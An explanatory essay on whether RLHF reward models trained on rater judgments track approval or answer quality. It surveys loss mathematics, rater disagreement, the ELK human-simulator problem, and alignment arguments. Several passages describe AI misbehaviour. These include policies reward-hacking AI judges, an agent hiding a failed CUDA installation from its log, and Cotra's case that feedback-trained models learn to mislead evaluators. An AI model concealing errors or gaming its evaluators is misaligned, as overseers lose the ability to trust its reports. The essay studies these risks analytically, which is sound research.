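# Whether a reward model trained on rater judgments can track anything beyond rater approval

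## How a reward model is made from rater judgments

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Developers train it on judgments about which answers are better, then use its scores to train the language model that the public uses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model that imitates the feedback, and optimising a language model (the "policy") to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The paper credits a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues with popularising the method.

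Developers train reward models on rater judgments because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick one. Researchers disagree about what a network trained on these picks measures, and their disagreement depends on details of the training.

### From a choice to a score

In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives a typical training example. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Answer B attributes the colour to "the way light interacts with the atmosphere and stuff". A rater, who may be a person or an AI system, reads both and picks A. The resulting record contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

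Rating forms usually ask raters to grade their preference between responses rather than just pick one. Some use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle; an early Anthropic form used eight points and no tie, so raters had to favor one response. Laboratories often also give raters pages of instructions on how to weigh helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, but seldom publish them. Most of this detail is lost before training. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of the same course that nearly everyone reduces the grades to "chosen" and "rejected".

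The network starts as a pretrained language model (the base model), so it already has that model's representations of text. A language model's last layer turns its internal representation of the text so far into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers replace that layer with a much smaller one that turns the representation at the end of the answer into one number. The new network reads the prompt with answer A and returns r(A), then reads the prompt with answer B and returns r(B). These numbers are meaningless at first, but training on many thousands of recorded picks adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

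To compare scores with picks, developers need a rule that turns two scores into a predicted choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. The loss, which is the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

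loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model scores A above B by 1.1. If the rater picks A, the loss is about 0.29, and training widens the gap slightly. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 1.39, and training narrows the gap by three times as much. When three in four raters pick A, these changes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.1, so a well-fitted gap predicts how often raters will pick A over B.

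Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out the rule's assumptions about raters in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The rule assumes that every answer has a fixed underlying value and that each rater perceives this value plus a personal bias. It also assumes that the difference between a rater's biases on two answers is a random draw from a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on zero. Under these assumptions, disagreement between raters is noise around a common value, and the model has no separate term for a mistake that most raters share.

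Sun and colleagues also point out that preference data are sparse. When the Bradley–Terry model ranks chatbots on a public leaderboard, 130 chatbots share more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to estimate a score for each. An answer in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little for any method to estimate a separate value for each answer. The reward model therefore has to learn from the text what sorts of answer win, and apply that to answers no rater has seen. How it will generalise to those answers is an open question.

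Raters usually compare answers to the same prompt, although they could in principle compare answers to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in avoiding this. Training on same-prompt comparisons leaves the overall level of the scores undetermined, because adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predicted preferences. Only the differences between scores for the same prompt carry information. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer. The average score was about −30 for one model and about +17 for another, so a score of 5 would be far above average for the first model and below average for the second.

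### What happens when a policy trains on the scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling: generate N answers, score them all, keep the top one. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the winners. Full reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Its usual objective is to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy, starting model)

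where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from that of the model it started as, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only reliable, if at all, on answers resembling the ones in its training data.

Errors that hardly matter when a reward model only scores answers can matter a great deal when its scores are used to select answers or train a policy. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one answer in a hundred and scores those answers above all others. It will look excellent on a random sample, but best-of-100 sampling will draw at least one overrated answer about 63% of the time and select one whenever it does. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse by shifting the policy towards producing such answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses this theoretically and concludes that errors among the highest-scoring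 answers determine how post-training turns out. A reward model can misrank two poor answers without doing much harm.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies against AI judges of various sizes and rated the stories with a larger, fixed reference model. In one run, a policy's reference rating rose to 803 points on an Elo scale (the kind used for chess players), then fell to 501 as training against the same judge continued. At that step, a policy trained against an untrained version of the judge was rated 542. A more accurate judge did not always produce a better policy. One judge that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of fixed story pairs produced a stronger policy than a later version of itself that agreed on 82.3%. Policies could also earn high ratings while behaving oddly. In one setting, 94% of the stories from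 a policy at its peak rating opened with the same line.

Raychev and colleagues attach a large qualification to these results, which is that the reference is another learned model, trained on Reddit votes, and may have its own faults. In seven of eight matched settings, the reference rated policies higher when they were trained with judges that gave only a verdict than with judges that reasoned first. But when a different AI judge compared a sample of the stories, it preferred the verdict-only policies in only 42 of 80 cases. What counts as a decline in quality depends on the rater, and this difficulty affects nearly every experiment in this area.

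### The kinds of reward model in use

A network that outputs a single number is a scalar reward model, which was the standard kind for years. By 2025 many developers had moved to generative reward models, which keep the word-producing layer and write out an assessment before giving a verdict. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the chip company NVIDIA built one by training Qwen3-235B, a large open model, with reinforcement learning on human preference data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of the same type reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, gives each a helpfulness score, and ranks them. NVIDIA says it made the change because generative reward models generalise better than Bradley–Terry ones and lower the risk of reward hacking, where a policy raises its score without getting better. The story-writing results suggest that some risk remains.

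Instead of training a reward model, other developers have an existing language model score answers against a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) does this with checklists and reports clearly better policies than when the judge gives one overall grade. Rubrics can be written by people, language models or both together; in *Chasing the Tail*, a language model writes a new rubric for each prompt. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), warns that policies can exploit a rubric's omissions and the judge's errors in applying it. An off-the-shelf judge is also less accurate on a specialised task than one trained for it. The 4-billion-parameter judge in the story-writing experiments agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time before training and 83.2% after it.

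Developers can do without raters on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as code that must pass a test. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training on rewards that are either checkable or graded by rubric as "now a standard stage of post-training". Many requests to a language model have no such check, and their labels still come from someone's opinion.

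### Who the raters are, and how often they agree

The rater may be a paid generalist, a specialist, a member of the public voting on a website, or another language model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), one of the larger open datasets, contains 40,476 human-labelled comparisons, 54% of them labelled by specialists in science, programming or particular languages. Different kinds of rater are also commonly combined. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), language models label most of the data under human guidance. When the models had similar human-labelled cases to consult, they matched human-verified labels on 93% of uncontroversial comparisons and 84% of debatable ones.

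Two human raters who compare the same pair of answers pick the same one roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the time, against half by chance. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 comparisons and cites a range of 60–75% from other work. Raters also sometimes change their own minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons, including 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. The sample is small, and its subject, how a chatbot should use what it remembers about a user, is more a matter of taste than most. Still, the result implies that a reward model that predicts individual picks with 80% accuracy may have little room to improve on that measure.

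Published datasets often show more agreement than this because their makers clean them. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports agreement as a weighted kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness was initially 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after the developers kept only the three raters who agreed most, out of up to five per answer, and the labelling company reviewed each label at least twice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports values above 0.8 throughout. This kind of cleaning removes careless mistakes, but it presumably also removes some honest disagreement about hard cases.

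High agreement also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because raters who overlook the same error can still agree. The AI raters in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but they could have done so while sharing the same faults. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which human raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries.

### The target and the function

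The loss trains the reward model to predict the raters' choices. Training produces a function that assigns each text a number, and its scores may not match those choices. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human preferences on pairs that had a clear human winner. The better model picked the winner in 87.5% of mathematics pairs and 73.9% of coding pairs, and the other in 70.8% and 57.3%. Some of the misses will come from noise in the labels, and some from failures of the reward model. In a few, the reward model might have scored the better answer higher while the human chose wrongly. An accuracy figure cannot separate these cases, because every disagreement with the human choice counts as an error.

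Developers want a policy that gives good answers, which reward-model accuracy measures only indirectly, so Lambert calls it "a proxy for a proxy." On most pairs, raters choose the better answer, so a function that follows rater choices and one that follows quality will give the same scores. The two differ where raters predictably choose the worse answer. The question is whether the trained function also favors the worse answer in those cases, or whether it can score the better one higher even though the labels it learned from would not.

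## Approval, quality and what it means to track either

Finding out whether a reward model's scores track approval or quality requires exact definitions of both and a way to vary one without the other.

### Four things a score could follow

Approval is the judgment that the actual raters would give under the actual rating conditions. The definition includes the conditions because they change the judgment. Casper and colleagues point out that raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners, and that too little time or attention can have the same effect as hiding part of the answer. The form of the question matters too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments in which people chose A over B but rated B higher on a numerical scale. In the paper's own analysis of rating data, dropping the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority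 verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

Informed approval is the judgment the same raters would give with full information and enough time. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes an AI that takes whichever action its overseer would rate highest "if he considered it at length". That leaves open how long the overseer has and what help he gets. A usable definition specifies both, such as a week with a search engine and permission to run the code. Raters with that much help can still be wrong, so informed approval can differ from quality. If the definition instead gave raters whatever they needed to judge correctly, the two would match by definition and there would be nothing left to compare.

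Quality is how well an answer meets the standard in the raters' instructions, whether or not the raters can tell. This works only if the standard is reasonably definite. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Each can apply their own reading consistently. When a reward model departs from one rater's picks, it may therefore be following another rater's standard rather than correcting a mistake.

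A surface cue is a feature, such as length, format or confident tone, that correlates with approval without making an answer better. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) separate the attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factuality and relevance, from "spurious" ones that only correlate with preferences. They assume that the link between the quality-determining attributes and the true reward would survive a change of labellers, while the spurious correlations might not. This suggests a rough way to identify a surface cue, by checking whether the preference for it disappears with different raters. But the test would miss a surface cue that nearly all raters favour. Their training method also uses a language model to list the attributes that determine quality, so "quality" there partly means what that model lists as relevant.

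Only some surface cues influence raters. If a confident tone persuades them, a reward model that scores confident answers higher may be tracking approval. If long answers merely happened to be better in the training data, a reward model that scores other answers higher for their length may be tracking neither approval nor quality.

### Changing one thing at a time

A score tracks a property if it changes when that property changes and everything else stays fixed. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, write this as an average over prompts and answers:

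effect = average of [ r(answer with the property) − r(same answer without it) ]

Reber and colleagues show why comparing the average scores of answers with and without a property is a misleading way to measure that property's effect on reward. Suppose the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will give negative reviews lower scores on average, so the comparison will suggest an effect of sentiment that doesn't exist.

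Reber and colleagues have a language model rewrite each answer to flip a property. The model also makes changes nobody requested, typically fixing typos, so the original and the rewrite differ in more than the property. The researchers therefore have the model rewrite the rewrite, flipping the property back, and compare the two rewritten versions, both free of typos. The unwanted changes cancel on average if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if their effect on the reward model's score adds to that of the property.

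Quality is harder to isolate than sentiment. If a rewriter corrects an error that raters would have noticed, quality and approval both rise, and a higher reward score could reflect either. An edit that isolates quality must leave approval unchanged, for instance by correcting an error that no rater would have noticed. A rewriter can isolate approval by making a wrong answer more persuasive but no more accurate.

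### Where approval and quality come apart

How an answer looks to a rater depends on its quality and its presentation. The rater's judgment depends on how the answer looks and on the rater's knowledge and patience. Sound arguments usually look sound, so approval is evidence of quality.

Suppose that of 100 answers, 55 are correct and convincing, 25 are wrong and unconvincing, 12 are wrong but convincing, and 8 are correct but unconvincing. Raters approve of the 67 convincing answers, and 82% of those are correct. A score that tracked approval perfectly would agree with one that tracked correctness perfectly on 80 answers, so an observer could tell which score was which only from the other 20.

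| | Convincing to the raters | Unconvincing to the raters |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | High score on either hypothesis | Low if the score tracks approval, high if it tracks quality |
| **Wrong** | High if the score tracks approval, low if it tracks quality | Low score on either hypothesis |

Only score differences between answers to the same prompt carry information, so the clearest test compares a wrong but convincing answer with a correct but unconvincing one. Raters prefer the wrong answer, while a score that tracks quality ranks the correct one higher. A weaker test adds an error that raters miss to a correct, convincing answer and compares the two versions. Raters split about evenly between them, so a score that tracks approval should be almost the same for both.

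A blind spot is a class of answers for which most raters prefer the worse of two answers. Raters' mistakes there are systematic errors, meaning that the kind of answer predicts them. Random slips matter less, because if one rater in five clicks the wrong button, four in five still choose the better answer, and a reward model that fits those choices will score it higher.

The cells where both hypotheses agree are also useful. If raters recognize that a long, nicely formatted answer is wrong, the answer should get a low score whether the model tracks approval or quality, so a high score suggests that the model is responding to a surface cue.

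None of these tests works if the same raters also decide which answers are correct. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a bias affecting a whole group of raters can't be detected with test data from the same group. Somebody has to establish quality some other way, which is harder for some kinds of answers than for others.

### A proof, a program, a diagnosis and a poem

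Suppose a proof contains an invalid step that every rater accepts. The proof is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, and if a proof checker finds the bad step, the raters' unanimity does not matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives a parallel from the philosopher Crispin Wright: people can usually see whether a surface is square, but measurement takes precedence over their judgment. Informed approval agrees with quality here if the raters would find the bad step given a month. If they could not find it however long they had, they would keep approving of the proof, and informed approval would be wrong too.

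A program that works in the demonstration but deletes data whenever a file name contains a space is an easier case. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, reports that participants commonly judged only the visible result. One described checking a few functions and carrying on without reading the code. Seeing the program run once on a file with a space in its name would reverse such a person's verdict, so informed approval here is close to quality and very different from actual approval.

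The program also shows that any reward model's score can track quality only as far as the model's input contains evidence of it. If the code is part of the answer, the network's input includes lines that the rater skipped, which gives it information the rater didn't use. But if the bug appears only on servers with an unusual configuration that the prompt doesn't mention, the same program is good for one user and bad for another, and a network whose input is only the text must give it the same score both times.

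A medical answer might recommend two drugs that are dangerous together, a danger only a specialist would recognize. Generalist raters would find the answer convincing and specialists would not, so whether a score "tracks approval" depends on whose approval is meant. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that changes in annotation quality can lead to drastically different insights, and that in many cases existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters. Outperforming those raters is limited evidence of tracking quality, because a model could do so by averaging out their individual mistakes while still repeating the mistakes they share.

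This case also raises a problem for the idea of informed approval. A generalist who had learned enough pharmacology to catch the error would, for rating purposes, be a different rater. If a specialist explains the problem instead, the generalist's new verdict largely reflects the specialist's judgment.

A rater with thirty seconds per item might prefer the poem that rhymes neatly and ends on a moral, then prefer the other poem after several readings. A rater's judgment of the program could change with more time in the same way. But the deleted data could show that even a careful judgment of the program was wrong, and it is much less clear what could show that about a judgment of a poem.

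### Where quality may consist in informed approval

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love exactly the pious actions, but disagree about whether the gods love them because they are pious or whether the gods' love makes them pious. Wright asks similarly whether any judgment people make under good conditions detects a fact or determines one. He thinks judgments of shape detect the shapes things have, while judgments of colour determine what colour things are. To be red, on his account, is to be judged red by suitable observers in ordinary good light. *On the limits of idealized values* applies the distinction to value, where a person's idealised attitudes might make something valuable for that person or only reflect value that was already there.

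In David Hume's theory of taste, a poem's quality is more like a colour than a shape, because it depends on how people respond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics*, Hume identified the standard of taste with the joint verdict of "true critics", people with strong sense, delicate sentiment, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. If he was right, and if informed approval means the approval of such people, then informed approval and quality could not differ for any poem, and it would be meaningless to ask which of the two a score tracks.

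One serious difficulty with this is the old complaint that the theory is circular, because it defines the best art as what true critics endorse and true critics as the people who endorse the best art. Identifying the critics by Hume's five marks breaks the circle, but then somebody has to judge whether a critic's sentiment is delicate enough. Wright's account explicitly rules out the circular version, since it requires good conditions for judging to be described without presupposing the facts that the judgments are supposed to determine.

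The other difficulty is that even qualified critics disagree. Hume allowed that they can differ blamelessly, through temperament or culture, and scholars dispute whether he expected their verdicts to converge. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) argues that the critics' joint verdict sets the standard because it encompasses these differences. If so, two good poems may have no fixed order, and giving each a single score will rank them anyway. Some raters may not even have a stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which people who answered the same political questions months apart gave nearly random replies on several issues. More time with a poem might give such a rater a preference they didn't have before.

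Even if Hume was right, the only distinction we lose is the one between quality and informed approval. A rater's thirty-second pick can still differ from their considered one, and the training data contains the thirty-second pick. Most answers also mix the two kinds of merit. An explanation of why the sky is blue can be graceful, which may depend on its readers, and still be false whatever they think of it.

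### Three claims about a reward model

When people argue over whether a reward model "knows" which answer is better, they may have any of three claims in mind.

The representation claim is that the network's internal activations contain information about quality. This could be true even if the score did not depend on that information. The base model may already have contained it before any rater was involved. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about the goals of advanced AI systems, draws a similar distinction. One participant expects such a system to form a roughly human concept of happiness but not to aim at happiness in its planning.

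The sensitivity claim is that the score changes when quality changes. This should hold for any useful reward model, even one that tracks only approval, because raters notice many differences in quality.

The blind-spot claim is that the score depends on quality even where raters would err. This is the claim in dispute, and the other two together don't establish it. A network could contain the fact that two drugs are dangerous together, mark down every error that generalist raters catch, and still score a dangerous answer about them as highly as those raters would.

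*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same ambiguity. In its example, one network predicts what a vault's camera will show, and a second network uses those predictions to answer questions about a diamond in the vault. The second network could be a "direct translator", which reports what a human should believe about the diamond, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when something has fooled the human, such as tampering with the camera. If the humans who labelled the training examples made no mistakes, both fit the data equally well.

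A simplified formula shows why the sensitivity and blind-spot claims need different evidence:

change in score = a × (change in approval) + b × (change in quality)

Suppose a reward model's score is a × approval + b × quality, so a model that tracks only approval has b = 0. Correcting an error that raters notice raises approval, so the score rises whether or not b is zero. If raters don't notice the error, correcting it doesn't change approval, and any rise in the score must come from the quality term. When raters prefer the worse answer, the two terms favor different answers, and the ranking depends on which term differs more between them.

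The blind-spot claim can therefore hold to different degrees. Suppose three in four raters prefer a wrong answer to the correct one. A reward model that matches their preferences scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher. If the gap is only 0.4, quality may be influencing the scores somewhat, but best-of-N sampling between the two would still select the wrong answer. The reward model favors the correct answer only if the gap falls below zero.

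A gap of 0.4 could also arise because the model was trained too little, leaving all its gaps too small. Pairs on which three in four raters prefer the *better* answer would help distinguish the two explanations. An undertrained approval tracker should show a gap of about 0.4 there as well, while a score that gives weight to quality should show a clearly larger one.

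## The argument that a reward model can only learn approval

There is a short argument against the blind-spot claim that doesn't require anyone to examine a network. Each label records what a rater thought, and training adjusts the network only to match the labels, so the score should follow the raters' opinions even where those opinions are wrong. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Labels record raters' judgments, not the quality of the answers.
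2. The training loss is lowest when the reward model predicts those judgments exactly, mistakes included.
3. Raters make systematic errors, so on some kinds of answer most of them prefer the worse one.
4. Training brings the network close to the function with the lowest loss, even on kinds of answer that the training data doesn't contain.

If all four hold, a trained reward model will score the worse answer higher wherever most raters would prefer it.

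### The score gap with the lowest loss

The claim about the loss follows from the formula. Take one prompt with two answers, let p be the share of raters who prefer the first, and let d be the score gap, r(first) − r(second). With unlimited data, a share p of the recorded picks go to the first answer and the rest to the second, so the average loss on this pair is

L(d) = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

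The slope of this function is sigmoid(d) − p. The loss therefore falls as long as the predicted preference is below p and rises once it is above p, which puts the minimum where sigmoid(d) = p. Solving for d gives

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

Quality doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose 65% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The average loss is lowest, at 0.65, when the wrong answer scores ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62, higher. Scoring the two answers equally gives a slightly higher loss of 0.69. A reward model that scored the correct answer 0.62 higher would have a loss of 0.83, and further training on the same judgments would push it towards scoring the wrong answer higher.

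The result doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry rule. Suppose a generative reward model gives only a verdict, and in training it gets 1 point for matching a recorded pick and 0 otherwise. It averages 0.65 points by choosing the confident answer and 0.35 by choosing the correct one.

By the same mathematics, a reward model fitted to good judgments recovers what those judgments were about. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a 2023 result that if people see everything relevant and choose according to true value plus the usual noise, their choice probabilities determine the true values up to a constant. This is because the sigmoid can be inverted, so each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in value. If the judgments are mistaken, the reward model recovers the mistake just as precisely.

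A mistake flips the ranking only when more than half of raters make it. If 45% fall for the confident answer, the correct one still comes out 0.20 ahead. (Researchers dispute what experiments with deliberately corrupted labels show about this.)

### When raters disagree for reasons the network cannot see

So far each pair has had its own ideal gap, but a reward model gives each answer one score and uses it in every comparison. If 65% of raters prefer A to B and 65% prefer B to C, the two gaps add up to 1.24, so the model predicts that 78% will prefer A to C. The actual share may differ, especially if raters want different things.

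Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the network's input, such as the rater's income, mood, expertise or reading of the instructions. They prove that when hidden context is present, the Bradley–Terry loss ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another one. The name comes from an old voting rule that ranks candidates the same way.

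The Borda count can disagree with the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40. But every rater prefers B to C, which gives B an average win rate of 70% against A's 60%, so the reward model should rank B first. Without C in the comparison set, A would come first. "Approval" in the argument's conclusion is therefore less definite than what most raters prefer, because it depends partly on which other answers they compared.

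*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a general feature of RLHF, in which any training objective amounts to a rule for combining people's preferences, whether or not its designers chose one. It also cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model's possible answers form a vast structured space and the model changes as the data come in. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random from a finite set, and a function that can give each answer any score. It describes the loss's ideal target, which an actual reward model may only roughly match.

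Hidden context can include how much an outcome matters to each user, as well as which outcome they prefer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them say they don't want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing it and 20% gain 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, yet four in five comparisons favour leaving the information out. A model fitted by least squares to each user's numerical valuations would recover the average, but comparisons record only which option each user prefers.

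The same problem arises with expertise. Suppose three raters in ten are pharmacists who notice that an answer recommends a dangerous pair of drugs, and the other seven like the answer. The data don't show that the dissenting picks came from pharmacists, and the ideal score puts the dangerous answer 0.85 ahead. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose having the network estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. On a dataset that mixed helpfulness labels with harmlessness labels, this revealed the conflict between the two standards. Penalising answers with a wide range then made the model much less likely to prefer "jailbroken" responses, in which a chatbot complies with a harmful request. The same method might flag the pharmacists' dissent, but it presumably wouldn't help with an error that every rater makes, because there would be no disagreement to detect.

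### Who makes the argument, and about what

The best-known version is point 20 of *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He describes raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" and infers that the best predictor of human answers will predict the errors too. He regards this as a fact about the ratings, whatever system learns from them. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill those people.

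In point 16 of the same list, Yudkowsky argues that even hard training on an exact loss doesn't create something that keeps pursuing that loss in new situations. His example is that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly don't pursue it. He therefore doesn't claim that training will produce a system that pursues high ratings. Although his version of the argument is the most quoted, he would probably reject its fourth premise, at least for capable agents. This doesn't reassure him, because a system that departs from the raters' verdicts won't necessarily move toward quality.

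The alignment researcher John Wentworth goes further in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, where he explains point 20 to Eli Tyre, who doubts that predictable bias in the ratings would be catastrophic. Wentworth expects an AI to have a roughly human concept of happiness, which he thinks unlabelled text would be enough to teach. But he thinks training on ratings would aim the AI at the rating process rather than at happiness, because whenever happiness and high ratings diverge, pursuing the ratings earns more reward.

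Tyre suggests that a slightly wrong reward model might do only slight damage. Wentworth agrees that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but he worries that people's ratings are wildly wrong in some regions and that a strong optimiser will find those regions.

Ajeya Cotra made a related case in 2022. She argued that a capable model trained on human feedback across many tasks would learn to do whatever earned the best evaluation, including misleading the evaluators when it could, because honest behaviour would score worse in those cases.

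All three are mainly about a policy, or a more general agent that makes plans. A reward model doesn't choose actions, so it can't bribe a rater or tamper with a camera, and the parts of these arguments about seizing control don't apply to it. But the comparison between two functions on the training data still applies. Wherever most raters err, a function that predicts their picks has a lower loss than one that ranks by quality. If anything, this applies more directly to a reward model, because its training compares its output with the raters' own picks, while a policy usually learns from the reward model's scores.

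*Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a network in nearly the same position as a reward model. The paper's "human simulator" corresponds to a reward model that predicts approval, and its "direct translator" corresponds to one that uses whatever the network represents about an answer's quality. Preference datasets contain mistakes, and when most raters make the same mistake, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator.

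The Alignment Research Center, which published that report, later offered prizes for training methods that would favor the direct translator. *ELK prize results* reports that the organisers received 197 proposals and had a counterexample for each of the main families. One idea was to penalise answers that change abruptly when the situation barely changes. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of a security camera, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up entirely between two frames. A human simulator's answer to "is the diamond there?" would flip from no to yes at that attempt, while a direct translator's would stay the same. The organisers objected that the predicting network might represent the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the representation but greatly changes the situation it describes. Penalising abrupt changes could then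 count against the direct translator.

These counterexamples describe networks that might exist, and nobody has shown that training produces them. Several assume that simulating the human takes less computation than translating. This may or may not be true of reward models. Predicting that a rater will like a confident paragraph takes little computation, but if the base model already represents the paragraph as false, using that representation may not take much either.

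### What labels alone leave undetermined

The human-simulator problem concerns which of two functions a model will learn in training. Mathematical work on RLHF also covers what anyone could infer about quality from raters' choices, given unlimited data and an ideal method.

Lang and colleagues study people who see only part of what an AI agent did. Each person forms a belief about what happened and then chooses, with the usual noise, according to the value they expect under that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that when what the person sees depends only on what happened, with no randomness, standard RLHF learns

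learned value = average true value of everything the person thinks may have happened

In the paper's main example, an agent must install a graphics driver and then a second package called CUDA. The CUDA installation fails, and the agent can either leave the error message in the log or run a command that hides it. A person who sees a log with no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried to install it.

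Suppose, for illustration, that an untouched system with just the driver is worth 1, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5. If the person thinks there is a 10% chance that a quiet log conceals a failure, the quiet log is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4 to them. The reward learned from this person's choices therefore gives the hidden failure 0.4 and the visible one −4, although hiding the error made things worse. With these values, hiding the error earns less reward than showing it only if the person thinks the chance of a concealed failure is above five in six.

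Lang and colleagues also show that this pattern is general. When the policies that look best to the human aren't actually the best, each of them must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly best policy: it makes the human overestimate it more, or it sacrifices real performance to correct the human's doubts. The second fault is like a doctoral student spending the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan next week's.

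A developer could try to correct for what raters can't see by modeling what they believe when they read each log. Lang and colleagues find that even if the developer knew those beliefs exactly, the raters' choices may not determine the true values. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log with or without the error-hiding command, so the choices reveal only an average of the values of the two versions. A reward function that gives an enormous bonus for hiding errors can therefore fit the data perfectly. In a second example, with different logging, the choices do determine the values. In four small simulations with artificial raters, accounting for beliefs produced the best policy three times and standard RLHF never did, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck.

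In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) make the beliefs more realistic. A person has an impression of how strongly each of a few features is present, rather than a probability for every possible course of events. In one example, an evaluator sees four pieces of code, and the relevant features are security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. One piece contains a vulnerability, which the evaluator misses. Since the evaluator perceives no vulnerability in any of the four, the feedback contains no information about how much they would dislike one, and it is compatible with a reward function that favors vulnerabilities.

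Adding a single example can fix this. Suppose the evaluator rated the program with the missed vulnerability +2 and also rates a valid program with an obvious vulnerability −3. If the developer knows what the evaluator noticed in each program, the 5-point difference must be due to the vulnerability. The developer can then subtract 5 from the misjudged program's rating, correcting it from +2 to −3.

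So labels that contain a mistake can still be enough to work out what the rater wanted, if the developer knows what the rater overlooked. Standard reward-model training doesn't use that knowledge and just fits the +2. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to supply a stand-in for the rater's beliefs, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

The problem is worse without an assumption like this about the rater. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong that behaviour alone isn't enough to learn both a person's values and how they choose. A rater who picks the confident wrong answer may value correctness but be easily impressed by confidence, or may simply value confidence. Both raters make the same picks, so more picks of the same kind won't tell them apart.

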